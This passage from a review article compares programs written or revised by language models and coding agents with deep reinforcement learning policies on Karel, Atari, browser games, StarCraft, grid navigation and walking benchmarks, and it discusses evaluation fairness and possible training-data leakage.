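LLM-GS solved all six of the original tasks. On DoorKey it converged within about 500,000 programs, whereas plain hill climbing had not converged after a million. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran each program on 32 layouts, so even this faster search used about 16 million episodes. LLM-GS also significantly outperformed hill climbing on OneStroke and Snake, though the researchers do not claim to have solved either task.

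GPT-4 also revised its own DoorKey programs without hill climbing, but improvement mostly stopped after two rounds of 32 programs. In one revision, GPT-4 received a program that scored 0.5 and a record of the robot's moves and the lines that produced them. It made the robot turn right in the second stage whenever the cell to its right was clear, which fixed the door problem in many layouts and raised the score to 0.81. These tests used a version of GPT-4 from April 2024, so they do not show how well current models could revise such programs.

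GPT-4 might have seen solutions in its training data, since Trivedi and colleagues published programs for the original tasks in 2021. This is less likely for the harder set, because the first complete solutions appeared in 2024 and GPT-4's knowledge cutoff was December 2023. LLM-GS again found better programs than plain hill climbing, with fewer trials, on two new tasks that Liu, Yu and colleagues invented.

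### Small networks with the program's inputs

The original experiments made deep RL look weak. Trivedi and colleagues trained one network that received the whole grid and another that received only the same readings as the program. The second was recurrent, so it could carry information from one step to the next. Both had mixed results on the small training grids and did badly on grids of 100 by 100 cells.

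The recurrent network had the same inputs as the programs, so unequal information cannot explain its failure. Memory was the harder part, because a robot going up a staircase and one coming down can have identical readings but need different actions. A program can tell the two situations apart by which line it is executing, but a recurrent network has to learn what to remember, which makes it harder to train.

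Rajabpour and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a plain one with a hidden layer of just 32 units, and added the robot's last action to its inputs. They trained it for two million environment steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard deep RL algorithm. The next table gives returns on the training grids (8 or 12 cells per side) and then on the 100-by-100 grids.

| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Recurrent network, program's readings | Small network, program's readings and last action |
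|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The small network matched or beat LEAPS on every task at both sizes. It succeeded in all 30 training runs on the first four tasks, so the result does not depend on a few lucky runs. As with the cautious reward in TORCS, a simple change to the neural training removed most of the programs' advantage. The input to the network that received the whole grid changed with the grid's size, so Trivedi and colleagues had to train it again from scratch on the large StairClimber and Maze grids. Its zeros on those two tasks therefore show that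 it failed to learn them on large grids, rather than that it failed to transfer what it had learned.

No method worked on Harvester at the larger grid size, but the test was harsher than necessary. Rajabpour and colleagues stopped each episode after 10,000 actions. Clearing a grid of nearly 10,000 cells takes about two actions per cell, one to pick up the marker and one to move, so even a perfect policy would have scored only about 0.5.

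By then, LEAPS was no longer the best source of programs. On the small grids, hill climbing and the small network both scored 1.00 on the first four tasks, but on Harvester hill climbing scored 1.00 and the network 0.59, even though both had the same readings. Memory is again the likely reason. A robot that sweeps the grid row by row must alternate between left and right turns, and its last action doesn't show which way it turned at the end of the previous row. A program can keep track by putting the two turns on different lines.

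With equal inputs, neither side wins on four of the tasks and programs win on Harvester, at least on small grids. Rajabpour and colleagues did not test the hill-climbing programs on large grids, nor their own network on CleanHouse or the harder set. Programs may have a real advantage on those tasks, which demand more memory or planning, but LEAPS's early lead is poor evidence for it.

For alignment purposes, a program only needs to match the network's performance. But a network this small is also fairly easy to understand. The four readings can occur in 16 combinations and the last action has five possible values, so after the first step the network can receive only 80 different inputs. Anyone could replace it with an 80-row table of action probabilities and read that instead.

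The number of steps each approach needs is harder to compare. A single neural training run takes only two million steps, which hill climbing would use on its first 1,250 programs if an episode lasts 100 actions. But Rajabpour and colleagues also had to find good training settings. The options they list make 216 combinations, each with three runs, so trying them all would take about 1.3 billion steps per task. Hill climbing's full budget would be about 1.6 billion steps, and Carvalho and colleagues used the same settings for every task. Rajabpour and colleagues mention only four other combinations that transferred perfectly on four of the five tasks, so a developer who skipped the tuning might well have missed the result.

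### SparseMaze

Rajabpour and colleagues argued that Karel's tasks are too easy to show what programs can do. In the original Maze, the robot always has a wall beside it, so it can reach the marker by following the wall on its right, which takes almost no memory. They designed SparseMaze, whose corridors are two cells wide, to make this strategy fail. They expected neural networks to struggle there because a robot that sees only the neighboring cells would have to remember where it has been.

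A recurrent network was trained with PPO for five million steps on mazes of 20 by 20 cells. Over 30 runs, its average return was 0.09 on mazes of that size and 0.11 on mazes of 100 by 100. As described earlier, FunSearch found breadth-first search on this task. FunSearch repeatedly prompts a language model (here the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder) to improve on the best programs so far. The program from its single run scored 1.00 at both sizes.

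Breadth-first search keeps a queue of cells to examine, with those nearest the start first. The next cell may be on the far side of the maze from the last one, so the method assumes the agent can "jump around" between cells, as Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge. A robot exploring the maze would have to walk back and forth between them.

The program printed in the paper avoids this by planning the whole route before the robot moves. It can plan ahead because it reads the full map of the walls and the goal's position, while the network received only the robot's local readings and its last action. Because their information differed so much, the scores of 1.00 and 0.09 do not show which representation is better. A fair test would give the network the map too, or make the program explore with the robot's sensors.

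The program is still easy to check. A reader who knows Python can recognize the algorithm and see that it works for mazes of any size. A careful reader can also notice that the code fails to mark the starting cell as visited, because it stores the cell's row and column as two separate numbers. This small error is harmless, since its only effect is that the search examines the starting cell twice. Karel's own language could not have expressed this program, because it has no variables to hold the queue.

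## Atari and other screen games: language models that write the controller

In Karel, GPT-4 wrote the first drafts and a separate search improved them. On Atari games, language models now do both, writing the controller in Python and revising it after reading a record of how it played. Atari has been a standard test of deep RL since 2013, when the deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play the console's games from raw screen pixels (*Learning to Play*, a 2026 survey of reinforcement learning in games). Most of the programs in this section get easier input than DQN did, because other software first turns the screen into a list of objects.

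### Revise after every game, keep the best

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, gave a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the format of the object list, the possible actions and the game's opening state, but no demonstration, rules or access to the simulator's source code. The model wrote a function that took the objects on the screen and returned an action such as "up", and this function played one episode by itself. The model then received the function, a record of the episode and the score, and wrote a new version. The cycle ran for 20 episodes. Each revision started from the latest version, even if an earlier one had scored higher, but the method saved the best version and returned it at the end.

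The controllers are fast because the language model does not run during play. They chose an action in 11.4 microseconds, compared with 76.5 microseconds for a neural network trained with PPO (the deep RL algorithm from the Karel experiments) and 1.29 seconds for a language model that picked every action itself.

Pong shows what a revision can do. The player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, the first side to 21 points wins, and the score is the difference in points. One early controller steered toward the ball's current height and held still whenever the paddle was within 8 pixels of it. It scored −8. The record of that episode showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late, and the model wrote this rule instead, given here in simplified notation:

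```
predicted_y = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
if paddle.y < predicted_y - 4:      down
else if paddle.y > predicted_y + 4: up
else:                               stay
```

Here y is measured downward from the top of the screen, and dy is the ball's vertical movement per step. Suppose the paddle and the ball are both at height 100 and the ball is moving down 3 pixels per step. Under the old rule, the paddle stays still for three steps, until the ball is more than 8 pixels away. Under the new rule, it starts moving toward 115 immediately. The next episode ended with a score of +18, and this was the controller Ahmed and colleagues reported for Pong.

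The idea drew on more than the record. The prompt includes advice to act on where things are going instead of where they are, and to use velocities to work that out. Haiku's training data presumably also included a good deal about Pong. Still, the model applied general advice to a particular failure and chose workable numbers in a single revision.

The program is short enough that a reader can find its flaws. It never uses the ball's horizontal position, so the paddle follows the ball even when the ball is moving toward the opponent. It also ignores bounces, so when the ball is near a wall, the program may aim at a point outside the playing field. A comment in the original code describes how far the ball will move in about 10 steps, but the code looks only 5 steps ahead, so anyone auditing the program has to read the code as well as the comments.

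### Six games against PPO

Ahmed and colleagues compared their programs with PPO on six games. After PPO had trained for 100,000 environment steps, the programs scored higher on all six. This was an easy test for the programs, since PPO normally trains on Atari for millions of steps. After PPO had trained for 20 million steps, the programs still scored higher on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, but PPO scored higher on Pong, Breakout and Freeway.

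Finding the programs took few language model calls and little gameplay. One run on each of the six games took 120 calls in total and 487,000 tokens (the word fragments that the model reads and writes), or about 4,000 tokens per call. The Pong controller appeared after 7 calls and 25,312 environment steps. A developer could not know at that point whether a later version would be better, so it is fairer to count all 20 episodes. At roughly 4,000 steps per episode, they took about 80,000 steps, 250 times fewer than the 20 million that PPO used.

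A network that learns from pixels has to learn to detect objects as well as play the game, so a fair comparison with a program requires giving both the same inputs. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) gave PPO and DQN the same object lists as their Python programs on eight Atari games. The programs reached their best scores in far less time, but how good those scores were varied by game.

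Nie and colleagues also found that how much play the model should see before each revision depends on the game. A longer stretch worked better in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while revising after a single step worked better in Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest. A developer with a new game would have to try both.

### What the best episode measures

Ahmed and colleagues took the best single-episode score from each of three runs and reported the median. This figure may overstate how well a controller usually plays. If one unchanged controller played 20 episodes and its scores followed a bell curve, its best score would be, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above its mean. Taking the median over three runs does not remove this bias, because every run has it.

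PPO has an advantage if its scores also come from its best training episodes, because it plays thousands of episodes in 20 million steps and the program plays 20. If PPO's scores are averages, the programs have the advantage. Either way, narrow wins and losses mean little without rerunning the stored programs on new episodes.

The same issue complicates Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that revisions often make a controller worse. Of the 360 Atari episodes, 72 percent scored below the best controller already found in their run, and 28 percent scored more than a quarter below the previous episode. Luck alone could produce the first figure. If the program never changed and its scores varied at random, about 3.6 of 20 episodes would set a new record, and the other 82 percent would fall below the best so far.

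The best version typically appeared at episode 5, which is better evidence. If luck alone decided which version scored best, every episode would be equally likely and the median would be around 10, unless many scores were tied. Later revisions therefore seem to have added little on average, although in some runs the best version came as late as episode 19. The harmful revisions made the strategy worse, since every version ran without crashing and returned only legal actions.

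### Stronger neural scores and stronger programs

PPO is a common baseline but far from the best neural agent on Atari. *Learning to Play* notes that by 2020 a single neural method had succeeded on all 57 games of the usual benchmark. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns a model of the game and plans with it, scored about 74,000 on Space Invaders and 864, the maximum, on Breakout, after far more training than any agent in the comparisons above.

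That is far beyond what earlier programs achieved on Space Invaders. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had already used a language model to revise Python programs that read object lists. The table gives the programs' scores, with training times in brackets.

| Game | Program | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) | 14.59 |
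| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) | 30.47 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) | 1,668.67 |

On Space Invaders, the program beat PPO but not DQN, and MuZero scored about 60 times higher, so the win over PPO is weak evidence that programs can compete with the best neural policies. The reported times also somewhat overstate the programs' speed advantage. Kuang and colleagues note that a highly optimized deep RL system running 32 games in parallel can reach about 450 on Breakout in 33 minutes, a higher score in less time than their program.

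Their programs also needed more human help than those in Code to Control. People divided each controller into functions in advance and wrote advice for different levels of performance. One function for Breakout aimed at valuable bricks and tried to tunnel through the wall. In Pong, the program never scored above 7 when feedback covered only short stretches of play, but it reached 21 with the full-game score and the written advice.

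On Breakout, programs have caught up with the best networks. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write and maintain a controller without training any network. Codex could watch replays, keep records and run its own experiments between revisions. Its program initially read the positions of the ball and paddle from the console's 128 bytes of memory, and its score rose over successive revisions from 387 to 507, 839 and finally 864.

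The version that scored 387 returned every ball but got stuck in a loop in which the ball kept missing the remaining bricks. Codex found the loop in the replay and broke it by adding a rule to hit the ball slightly off-center after a long time without a reward. A second change, which stopped the paddle from running too far ahead of fast, low balls, raised the score from 507 to 839. The final version scored 864 in each of three episodes.

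Python can therefore express a perfect Breakout player, so the programs of Ahmed and colleagues lost to PPO on that game because their search didn't find a good enough program. Codex may have found the better program because it used a stronger model (GPT-5.4) or because it had more freedom to investigate. Weng's other Atari results were uneven. Across 342 runs on 57 games, the median program did far better than PPO-style baselines at about one million environment steps, which is again early in training for a network. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration and gives few rewards, one run earned 400 points by playing back 86 prepared moves almost without looking at the screen. Such a program is easy to read but would fail as soon as something in the game changed.

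### Flappy Bird with different physics

Ahmed and colleagues also tested what happens to a finished program when the game changes. In Flappy Bird, the player makes a bird flap against gravity to guide it through gaps between pipes. Their method used 20 calls to the language model and 21,419 environment steps to find a program that survived to the test's limit of 20,000 steps. PPO needed two million environment steps to play comparably well.

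They then tested the best programs from three runs under eight changes to gravity, drag, flap strength, pipe speed and gap width. Without editing, all three survived to the limit under stronger gravity, drag that grows with speed, a mid-episode increase in gravity, and narrower gaps.

One of the programs shows why this is plausible. Unless a pipe is very close, the program flaps when the bird is more than 30 or 50 pixels below the center of the gap, depending on the distance to the pipe, and otherwise waits. Under stronger gravity the bird crosses that threshold sooner, so the program flaps sooner. It hardly uses the bird's falling speed. Three of its speed checks lead to waiting whatever the result, and only one, near the top of the screen, can change what the program does.

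Where a frozen program failed, the researchers searched for new numerical constants and left the rest of the code alone, with no further calls to the language model. This restored full survival in three cases and lengthened survival in two others. Refitting constants makes sense because, as *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) argues, language models write good program structure but choose precise numbers poorly. (For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues leave the numbers to a separate search from the start.)

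Reversing gravity required a new program, because the old one waits when the bird is too high, and with gravity reversed, waiting makes the bird rise further. The fix is to change which action follows which test, which refitting the constants cannot do. A developer can see this from the code before trying to refit it, whereas a network does not separate its rules from its numbers in this way.

### Working from an object list

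In all these tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the program received data about objects instead of images. For Atari, a tool called OCAtari converted each frame into a list of named objects with their positions, sizes and velocities, so the Pong program could read a value such as "Ball.dy" directly. Flappy Bird supplied a similar list. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot yet learn from pixels.

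This limits what someone can establish by reading the program. If the tool loses the ball, the Pong program returns "noop" and the paddle stands still. If the tool labels part of the scoreboard as the ball, the paddle will follow the scoreboard, and a reader couldn't detect the error from the program's text. A proof about the program covers what it does with a given list, but not whether the list matches the screen. In a car or a robot, a neural network would probably produce the list, and that network would need separate checks.

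Some programs do read pixels. In 2018, Wilson, Cussat-Blanc and colleagues evolved small programs from image-processing operations (*Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*), and many were competitive with the leading methods of the time. Weng had Codex replace the memory readings in its Breakout program with code that finds the ball, paddle and bricks by color. The new version scored 864 after seven episodes, or 14,504 steps. Those episodes cover only the conversion, because Codex had already worked out the strategy using the memory version.

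Breakout shows a few solid-colored shapes on a plain background, and Weng doubts that code alone could handle much harder images. He says he cannot imagine pure Python solving ImageNet, a standard test in which software names the objects in photographs. He suggests using small neural networks for perception and programs for the rules.

### Playing from the screen alone

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, tested programs that work from the screen on a much wider range of games. They used GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games that keep running while the player thinks. The language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote a program, submitted it for up to a minute of play, studied the recorded frames and revised it, with at most eight submissions. The programs could use image-processing libraries and ready-made services for tasks such as reading text or outlining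 objects.

One of the programs plays 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together on a four-by-four board. To read the board, it takes the median color of a small patch in each of the 16 cells and looks it up in a stored table of tile colors. It then simulates moving up and moving left, and chooses whichever merges more tiles. The program is 153 lines long and calls no neural network. It took about 5 milliseconds per decision and scored 3,192 in a recorded game, above the 1,024 the task required. But it depends on the exact position of the board and the exact colors, so it couldn't read the board if the color scheme changed.

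The table compares these programs with RTC-2B, a small vision-language model (a language model that also takes images). Qiu and colleagues trained it on other games to choose actions directly. The figures are percentages of progress toward each task's goal, averaged over four runs.

| Type of game | RTC-2B plays directly | Program from the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 27.40 | 42.80 |
| Platformer | 22.76 | 28.76 |
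| Puzzle | 35.74 | 70.81 |
| Runner | 43.41 | 53.22 |
| Simulation | 19.81 | 43.51 |
| All 170 tasks | 30.90 | 47.80 |

Programs led in every category, with the largest lead in puzzles and the smallest in platformers. The comparison favors them in two ways: the model that wrote the programs is much larger than RTC-2B, and each programming run reports the best of up to eight submissions, while RTC-2B played one longer episode. When Qwen3.8-27B played 31 of the tasks directly, mostly demanding ones, it made 26.46 percent progress, compared with 32.30 percent for the programs it wrote. The 95 percent interval for that difference runs from −1.60 to 13.15 points, so the programs' advantage could be due to the choice of tasks.

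These opponents also differ from the networks in the Atari tests, which had trained on the game they played. Qiu and colleagues gave an opponent that kind of training only for Stack, in which the player drops moving blocks onto a tower. After further training on Stack, RTC-2B averaged 3.25 of the 30 required layers, while the programs averaged about five. The results show that a language model can often do better by writing a program than by playing the game itself, but they don't show that the program would beat a network trained for millions of steps.

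On 89 of the 170 tasks, neither approach succeeded in any of its four runs. RTC-2B did better than the programs on five games, including Tetris and World's Hardest Game 2. Perception caused some of the programs' failures. In one session on Snake, the developer tried to track the snake's head by estimating its speed from moving pixels, and the first four programs ate 0, 0, 2 and 1 apples. After inspecting another session's code, the developer switched to estimating which grid cells the snake occupied and using breadth-first search to plan a path to the apple. The next program ate six apples and completed the task.

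However, better perception would not solve every game. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let programs read named values, including object positions, but only those that a human player could work out by looking at the game. If a program needed visible information that these values didn't include, the coding agent could ask for it. In the shooting game Strike Force Heroes, programs completed no tasks until another agent added the positions of the player, soldiers and flags, after which they completed four.

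Even with this help, 7 of the 50 test games ended without an acceptable program, including Celeste Classic 2, a difficult platformer, and Mindustry Classic. The standard was modest, since a program for a game with several tasks had to complete just over a quarter of them, and at least two. On each of the seven, the best of four vision-language models made some progress, from 7.5 percent on William and Sly to 60.6 percent on Petal Quest, although the game paused while those models generated their responses. Programs were far ahead on other games, with 100 percent progress in racing games against 18.2 percent for the vision-language models.

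When a program does work, it is much cheaper to run than the model that wrote it. Jiang and colleagues paid $10.80 per game for GPT-6.1 Sol to write one, and each hour of play then cost $0.13. Having the same model play directly cost $54.70 an hour, so the program became cheaper after about 12 minutes of play.

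## StarCraft, grid navigation and walking: coding agents that read the simulator's source

The language models in the Atari experiments had to work out each game from a short description and records of play. A simulator's source code contains the exact rules, including the reward calculation. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave that code to Codex, running gpt-6-astra, and asked it to write policies for 16 tasks. The programs outscored a standard deep RL method on 15 of them. On the StarCraft tasks, however, other researchers had trained networks to about the programs' level years earlier.

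### Reading, writing and testing

The tasks came in four families of four. For each family, Zhang and colleagues ran three separate sessions, each covering all four tasks. Codex read the source, wrote a program for every task, ran it, studied the scores and recorded moves, and revised it. It could attempt up to 1,600 episodes per task, including failed tests. When a new version scored well in a few dozen episodes, Codex extended the test to 100, and the version with the best 100-episode score became the final policy. The prompt banned training models or loading trained weights, so Codex was not allowed to put a neural network inside the program.

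The finished program runs without the language model or the simulator's source code, and at each step it receives the same observations as the networks it competes with. In StarCraft, every unit runs its own copy of the program, which receives only that unit's observations, legal actions and previous action.

The StarCraft tasks come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles against the game's built-in opponent. Most map names list the two armies. In 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which can strike only at close range. One of the programs for this map works as follows, in simplified notation:

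```
if enemy_in_range and steps_since_last_shot >= 5:
    shoot the weakest enemy in range
else if enemy_in_range or nearest_distance < 6.3:
    step away from the enemies
else if enemy_visible:
    step toward the nearest enemy
else:
    step right
```

A Stalker that shoots at step 20 backs away for four steps and can shoot again at step 25. Human players call this kiting, and it works because the Zealots spend most of the battle chasing. Every Stalker chooses its target by the same rule, so Stalkers with the same enemies in range shoot the same one without communicating. Zhang and colleagues' programs lost no Stalkers in 75 percent of battles on this map. Networks trained with QMIX, a deep RL method for teams, did so in 14 percent.

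### Fifteen wins in sixteen tasks

The table gives average scores over three sessions or training runs. The neural networks used for comparison were QMIX for StarCraft, MAPPO (a version of PPO for teams) for the particle tasks, in which simple agents coordinate their movements, DQN for grid navigation in MiniGrid, and PPO for landing and walking. StarCraft and MiniGrid scores are percentages of episodes won or completed. The other scores are returns, and higher is better even when they are negative.

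| Task | Trained network | Program, with source | Program, without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft: 3s_vs_5z | 69.8 | 100 | 100 |
| StarCraft: 8m_vs_9m | 94.8 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| StarCraft: 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 6.3 | 100 | 93.0 |
| StarCraft: corridor | 0 | 99.3 | 94.0 |
| Particles: Spread, 3 agents | −74.1 | −47.5 | −47.3 |
| Particles: Reference | −9.9 | −8.4 | −8.6 |
| Particles: Speaker-Listener | −8.3 | −7.5 | −7.6 |
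| Particles: Spread, 5 agents | −186.4 | −82.7 | −83.2 |
| MiniGrid: DoorKey | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| MiniGrid: FourRooms | 1.3 | 100 | 100 |
| MiniGrid: Dynamic Obstacles | 90.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MiniGrid: Memory | 22.0 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 228.4 | 289.6 | 291.4 |
| LunarLander with wind | 148.4 | 277.6 | 280.8 |
| BipedalWalker | 208.8 | 295.6 | 236.0 |
| BipedalWalker Hardcore | −95.9 | −13.4 | −28.2 |

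On StarCraft, the programs written with source access won 96.17 percent of battles on average, while QMIX won 42.71 percent. The programs did worse than QMIX only on 8m_vs_9m, where eight marines face nine. The only whole-number scores that fit the reported mean and standard deviation on that map are 65, 91 and 100. The search was unreliable there, but a developer who kept the best of the three programs would have one that won all 100 of its validation battles. Its true win rate may be slightly lower, because Codex picked each final version by its best validation score.

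Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with methods that learn a model of the environment as they go, and these were harder to beat. MBVD did better than the programs on 8m_vs_9m, SeqWM on Speaker-Listener, and DreamerV3 on both BipedalWalker tasks, in which a two-legged robot must walk across rough ground. The program's win over PPO on the Hardcore version, which adds obstacles such as stumps and pitfalls, means little. According to Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker*, the simulator's reference page, a fall loses 100 points and solving the task requires 300, so a program that averages −13 is far from completing the course.

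The programs' clearest advantage was that they needed less practice. On the StarCraft map 3s_vs_5z, Codex needed an average of 19,409 environment steps to find a program that won 80 percent of its battles, compared with about 1.6 million for QMIX. In DoorKey, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, Codex needed 1,789 steps and DreamerV3 needed 400,000. The difference was much smaller in BipedalWalker, where Codex took 529,773 steps to reach a return of 171, the level of the worst PPO run, and PPO took 633,333.

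These figures count validation episodes for Codex but not for the networks, which favors the networks. On the other hand, Codex worked on four StarCraft maps in one session and could apply what it learned on one map to another. Even added together, its steps on all four maps come to about 165,000, roughly a tenth of what QMIX used on 3s_vs_5z alone.

### Following instructions in BabyAI

BabyAI is a set of grid tasks with written instructions, such as going to a red ball or putting one object next to another. Neither Codex nor the neural networks could practice in the simulator here. Zhang and colleagues gave both 2,000 expert demonstrations per task, and also gave Codex the simulator's source. Over six tasks, Codex's programs completed an average of 99.28 percent of episodes, compared with 65.33 percent for Decision Transformer, the best of six learning methods. The difference was largest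 in PutNextLocal, where the programs always succeeded and no network did better than 19 percent.

Without any demonstrations, Codex wrote programs that succeeded in every test episode on all six tasks. With 256 demonstrations, their average success rate was 98.83 percent. The networks had to infer the meaning of the instructions from examples, while Codex could read how the simulator builds an instruction and checks whether the agent has carried it out. The result therefore measures the value of the source code (and whatever Codex already knew about BabyAI) more than the relative merits of programs and networks.

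The approach also worked with a smaller field of view. When the researchers cut it from 7 by 7 cells to 3 by 3 and had Codex write new programs, the success rate stayed at 100 percent in GoToSeq, where the agent must reach several destinations in order. The average episode grew from 60 steps to 136 because the agent had to search more.

### How much of the StarCraft lead survives

QMIX trained for only about 2 million steps, while nearly all the other online baselines had 10 million. Published results show how much difference longer training and better settings can make. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) trained MAPPO for up to 10 million steps on the same four maps. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared ordinary QMIX with versions tuned for each map.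 The tuned settings included the optimizer, the width of the network and how long QMIX explores at random.

| Map | QMIX (Zhang and colleagues) | QMIX, untuned (2021) | MAPPO (2021) | QMIX, tuned (2021) | Program, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 69.8 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 94.8 | 84 | 96.9 | 100 | 85.3 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 6.3 | 3 | 84.4 | 93 | 100 |
| corridor | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 |
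| Average | 42.7 | 45.8 | 95.3 | 98.3 | 96.2 |

The QMIX baseline in Zhang and colleagues' experiment performed about as well as the untuned version from 2021. The programs' lead shrinks from 53 points to about 1 against MAPPO, and they trail tuned QMIX by 2 points. Differences of a few points mean little, because the published figures are medians, which hide occasional failed runs, and the tuned QMIX scores are the best the researchers obtained. *SMACv2* (late 2022), which introduced a successor to the benchmark, described existing methods as strong on every original SMAC map.

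The programs may still be ahead on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where all three sessions ended with 100 wins out of 100. MAPPO's results on that map had a standard deviation of 34 points across training runs. The networks remain ahead on 8m_vs_9m, where MACA, a method from *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), won 99 percent of games after 8 million steps.

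Codex still needs fewer environment steps in these comparisons, but it doesn't necessarily cost less. Zhang and colleagues estimate the language model's cost at about $17 per StarCraft map. The researchers who tuned QMIX could collect 10 million steps in nine hours with a single consumer graphics card, though tuning multiplies that time because every setting needs its own training run. If a simulator is cheap to run, a developer could reasonably choose either method. Saving steps matters much more when each step is slow or wears out equipment, as with a physical robot, but there Codex would have no simulator source code to read.

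On the grid tasks, the DQN baseline had a more basic handicap. A standard DQN chooses each action from the current observation alone, whereas the programs could store what they had seen earlier in the episode. The Memory task requires remembering an object that is no longer visible, so a network without memory can do little better than guess. DreamerV3, which has memory, reached an 80 percent success rate in all three runs on DoorKey and FourRooms, in one run on Dynamic Obstacles and in none on Memory. The programs' lead over DreamerV3 on the last two tasks is therefore better evidence for the programs than their lead over DQN. As in Karel, though, a better-designed network might do much better.

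A landing score of 200 points counts as a solution in the simulator's source file, *lunar_lander.py*. Without wind, PPO's average of 228 and the program's 290 both meet that standard, though the program lands more efficiently. With wind, only the program's average reaches 200.

### Codex without the source

Zhang and colleagues repeated all 16 tasks with the source code removed. Codex still received a description of the task and the program's inputs and outputs, and could run tests. Its programs won 91.50 percent of the StarCraft battles, less than 5 points below the average with source. Win rates varied by more than 4 points between sessions both with and without source, so three sessions of each are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. The particle scores differed by less than half a point, the grid scores were all 100, and the LunarLander programs did slightly better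 without the source.

Source access helped most in BipedalWalker. Without it, the average return fell from 296 to 236 and results varied far more between sessions. In FourRooms, programs written with source access needed 28.4 moves on average, compared with 34.4 for the others. The source shows that each internal wall has exactly one opening, so once a program has found the opening, it can treat the rest of that wall as solid. Source access also helped a great deal in a set of kitchen tasks where Codex had to work only from recorded robot data and could not run tests.

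A second experiment found a larger effect. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs for 28 simulated robot tasks, such as packing parts or retrieving a blocked object. Access to the simulator's source code raised the average success rate from 86 to 95 percent with GPT-6 Astra and from 74 to 84 percent with Claude Opus 5.

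Some of that gain came from knowing the goal. Without the source, the agents had to infer what counted as success from rewards and images, and sometimes got it wrong. In a cube-sorting task, the programs written with GPT-6 Astra assigned cubes to bins by their order in the input, which worked with four cubes but failed every time with twenty. With source access, the programs read each cube's assigned bin, and average success rose from 43 to 95 percent. This matters for alignment because the programs looked correct on small tests while following the wrong rule.

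### What Codex may already have known

Codex may have done well without the source because it learned enough from test runs, or because its training data included these simulators, which are public and which people have written about for years. Removing the source from Codex's working folder does not rule out the second explanation.

The source files for two of the simulators include hand-written solutions: a landing controller for LunarLander and a walking controller for BipedalWalker, which Gymnasium suggests as a source of demonstrations. If Codex received complete copies of these files, it could start from working policies. Zhang and colleagues report that Codex stopped the walking robot from falling by lowering a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in its rules for standing on one leg and pushing off. The supplied walking controller uses the same 0.29 threshold in the same two phases.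 Codex apparently adapted and improved that controller, which is sensible engineering but weak evidence that it can derive a walking policy from a description of the physics.

In FourRooms, by contrast, the programs written without source access did not use the rule that each wall has one opening. They mapped what they saw and explored the rest, so Codex either did not remember that detail of a public simulator or did not think to use it. Merler and colleagues found similar evidence in their robot tasks. They concede that the models may have seen the benchmark code, but their records show that the agents ran experiments and substantially revised their programs. Some of the strategies were also new to those benchmarks, as far as the researchers know. In one case, the robot turned its scoop around and gripped it from the other side, which let it pick up many more balls at once.

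Another concern with StarCraft is that the original SMAC battles vary little from one episode to the next. In one program for 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the Zealots begin by moving up for six steps and then right for eight if the way is clear, regardless of which enemies they see. A fixed opening like this can work when the armies always start in much the same way. SMACv2 adds enough randomness that policies which ignore their observations fail on every map. It would be a better test of the programs, but it is also hard for neural networks. QMIX and MAPPO win very few battles there when the enemy has more units, especially when 20 units face 23.

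### Rewards only at the end

Deep RL depends on frequent rewards to learn which actions help. The usual SMAC reward gives points for damage and kills as well as victory. Zhang and colleagues kept only the reward for the outcome, deleted the code for the other rewards from the source that Codex read, and repeated the experiment. QMIX then won no battles on the four maps. Codex's new programs still won every battle on three of them, but only 56 percent on 8m_vs_9m, down from 85 percent. Win rates on that map had ranged from 65 to 100 percent across sessions with the usual reward, so some of the drop may be chance.

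The programs also kept their perfect score in DoorKey. In LunarLander, a landing now scored 100, a crash −100 and a timeout 0. The programs averaged 100 without wind and 97 with it, so they landed safely almost every time. PPO averaged −19 with wind.

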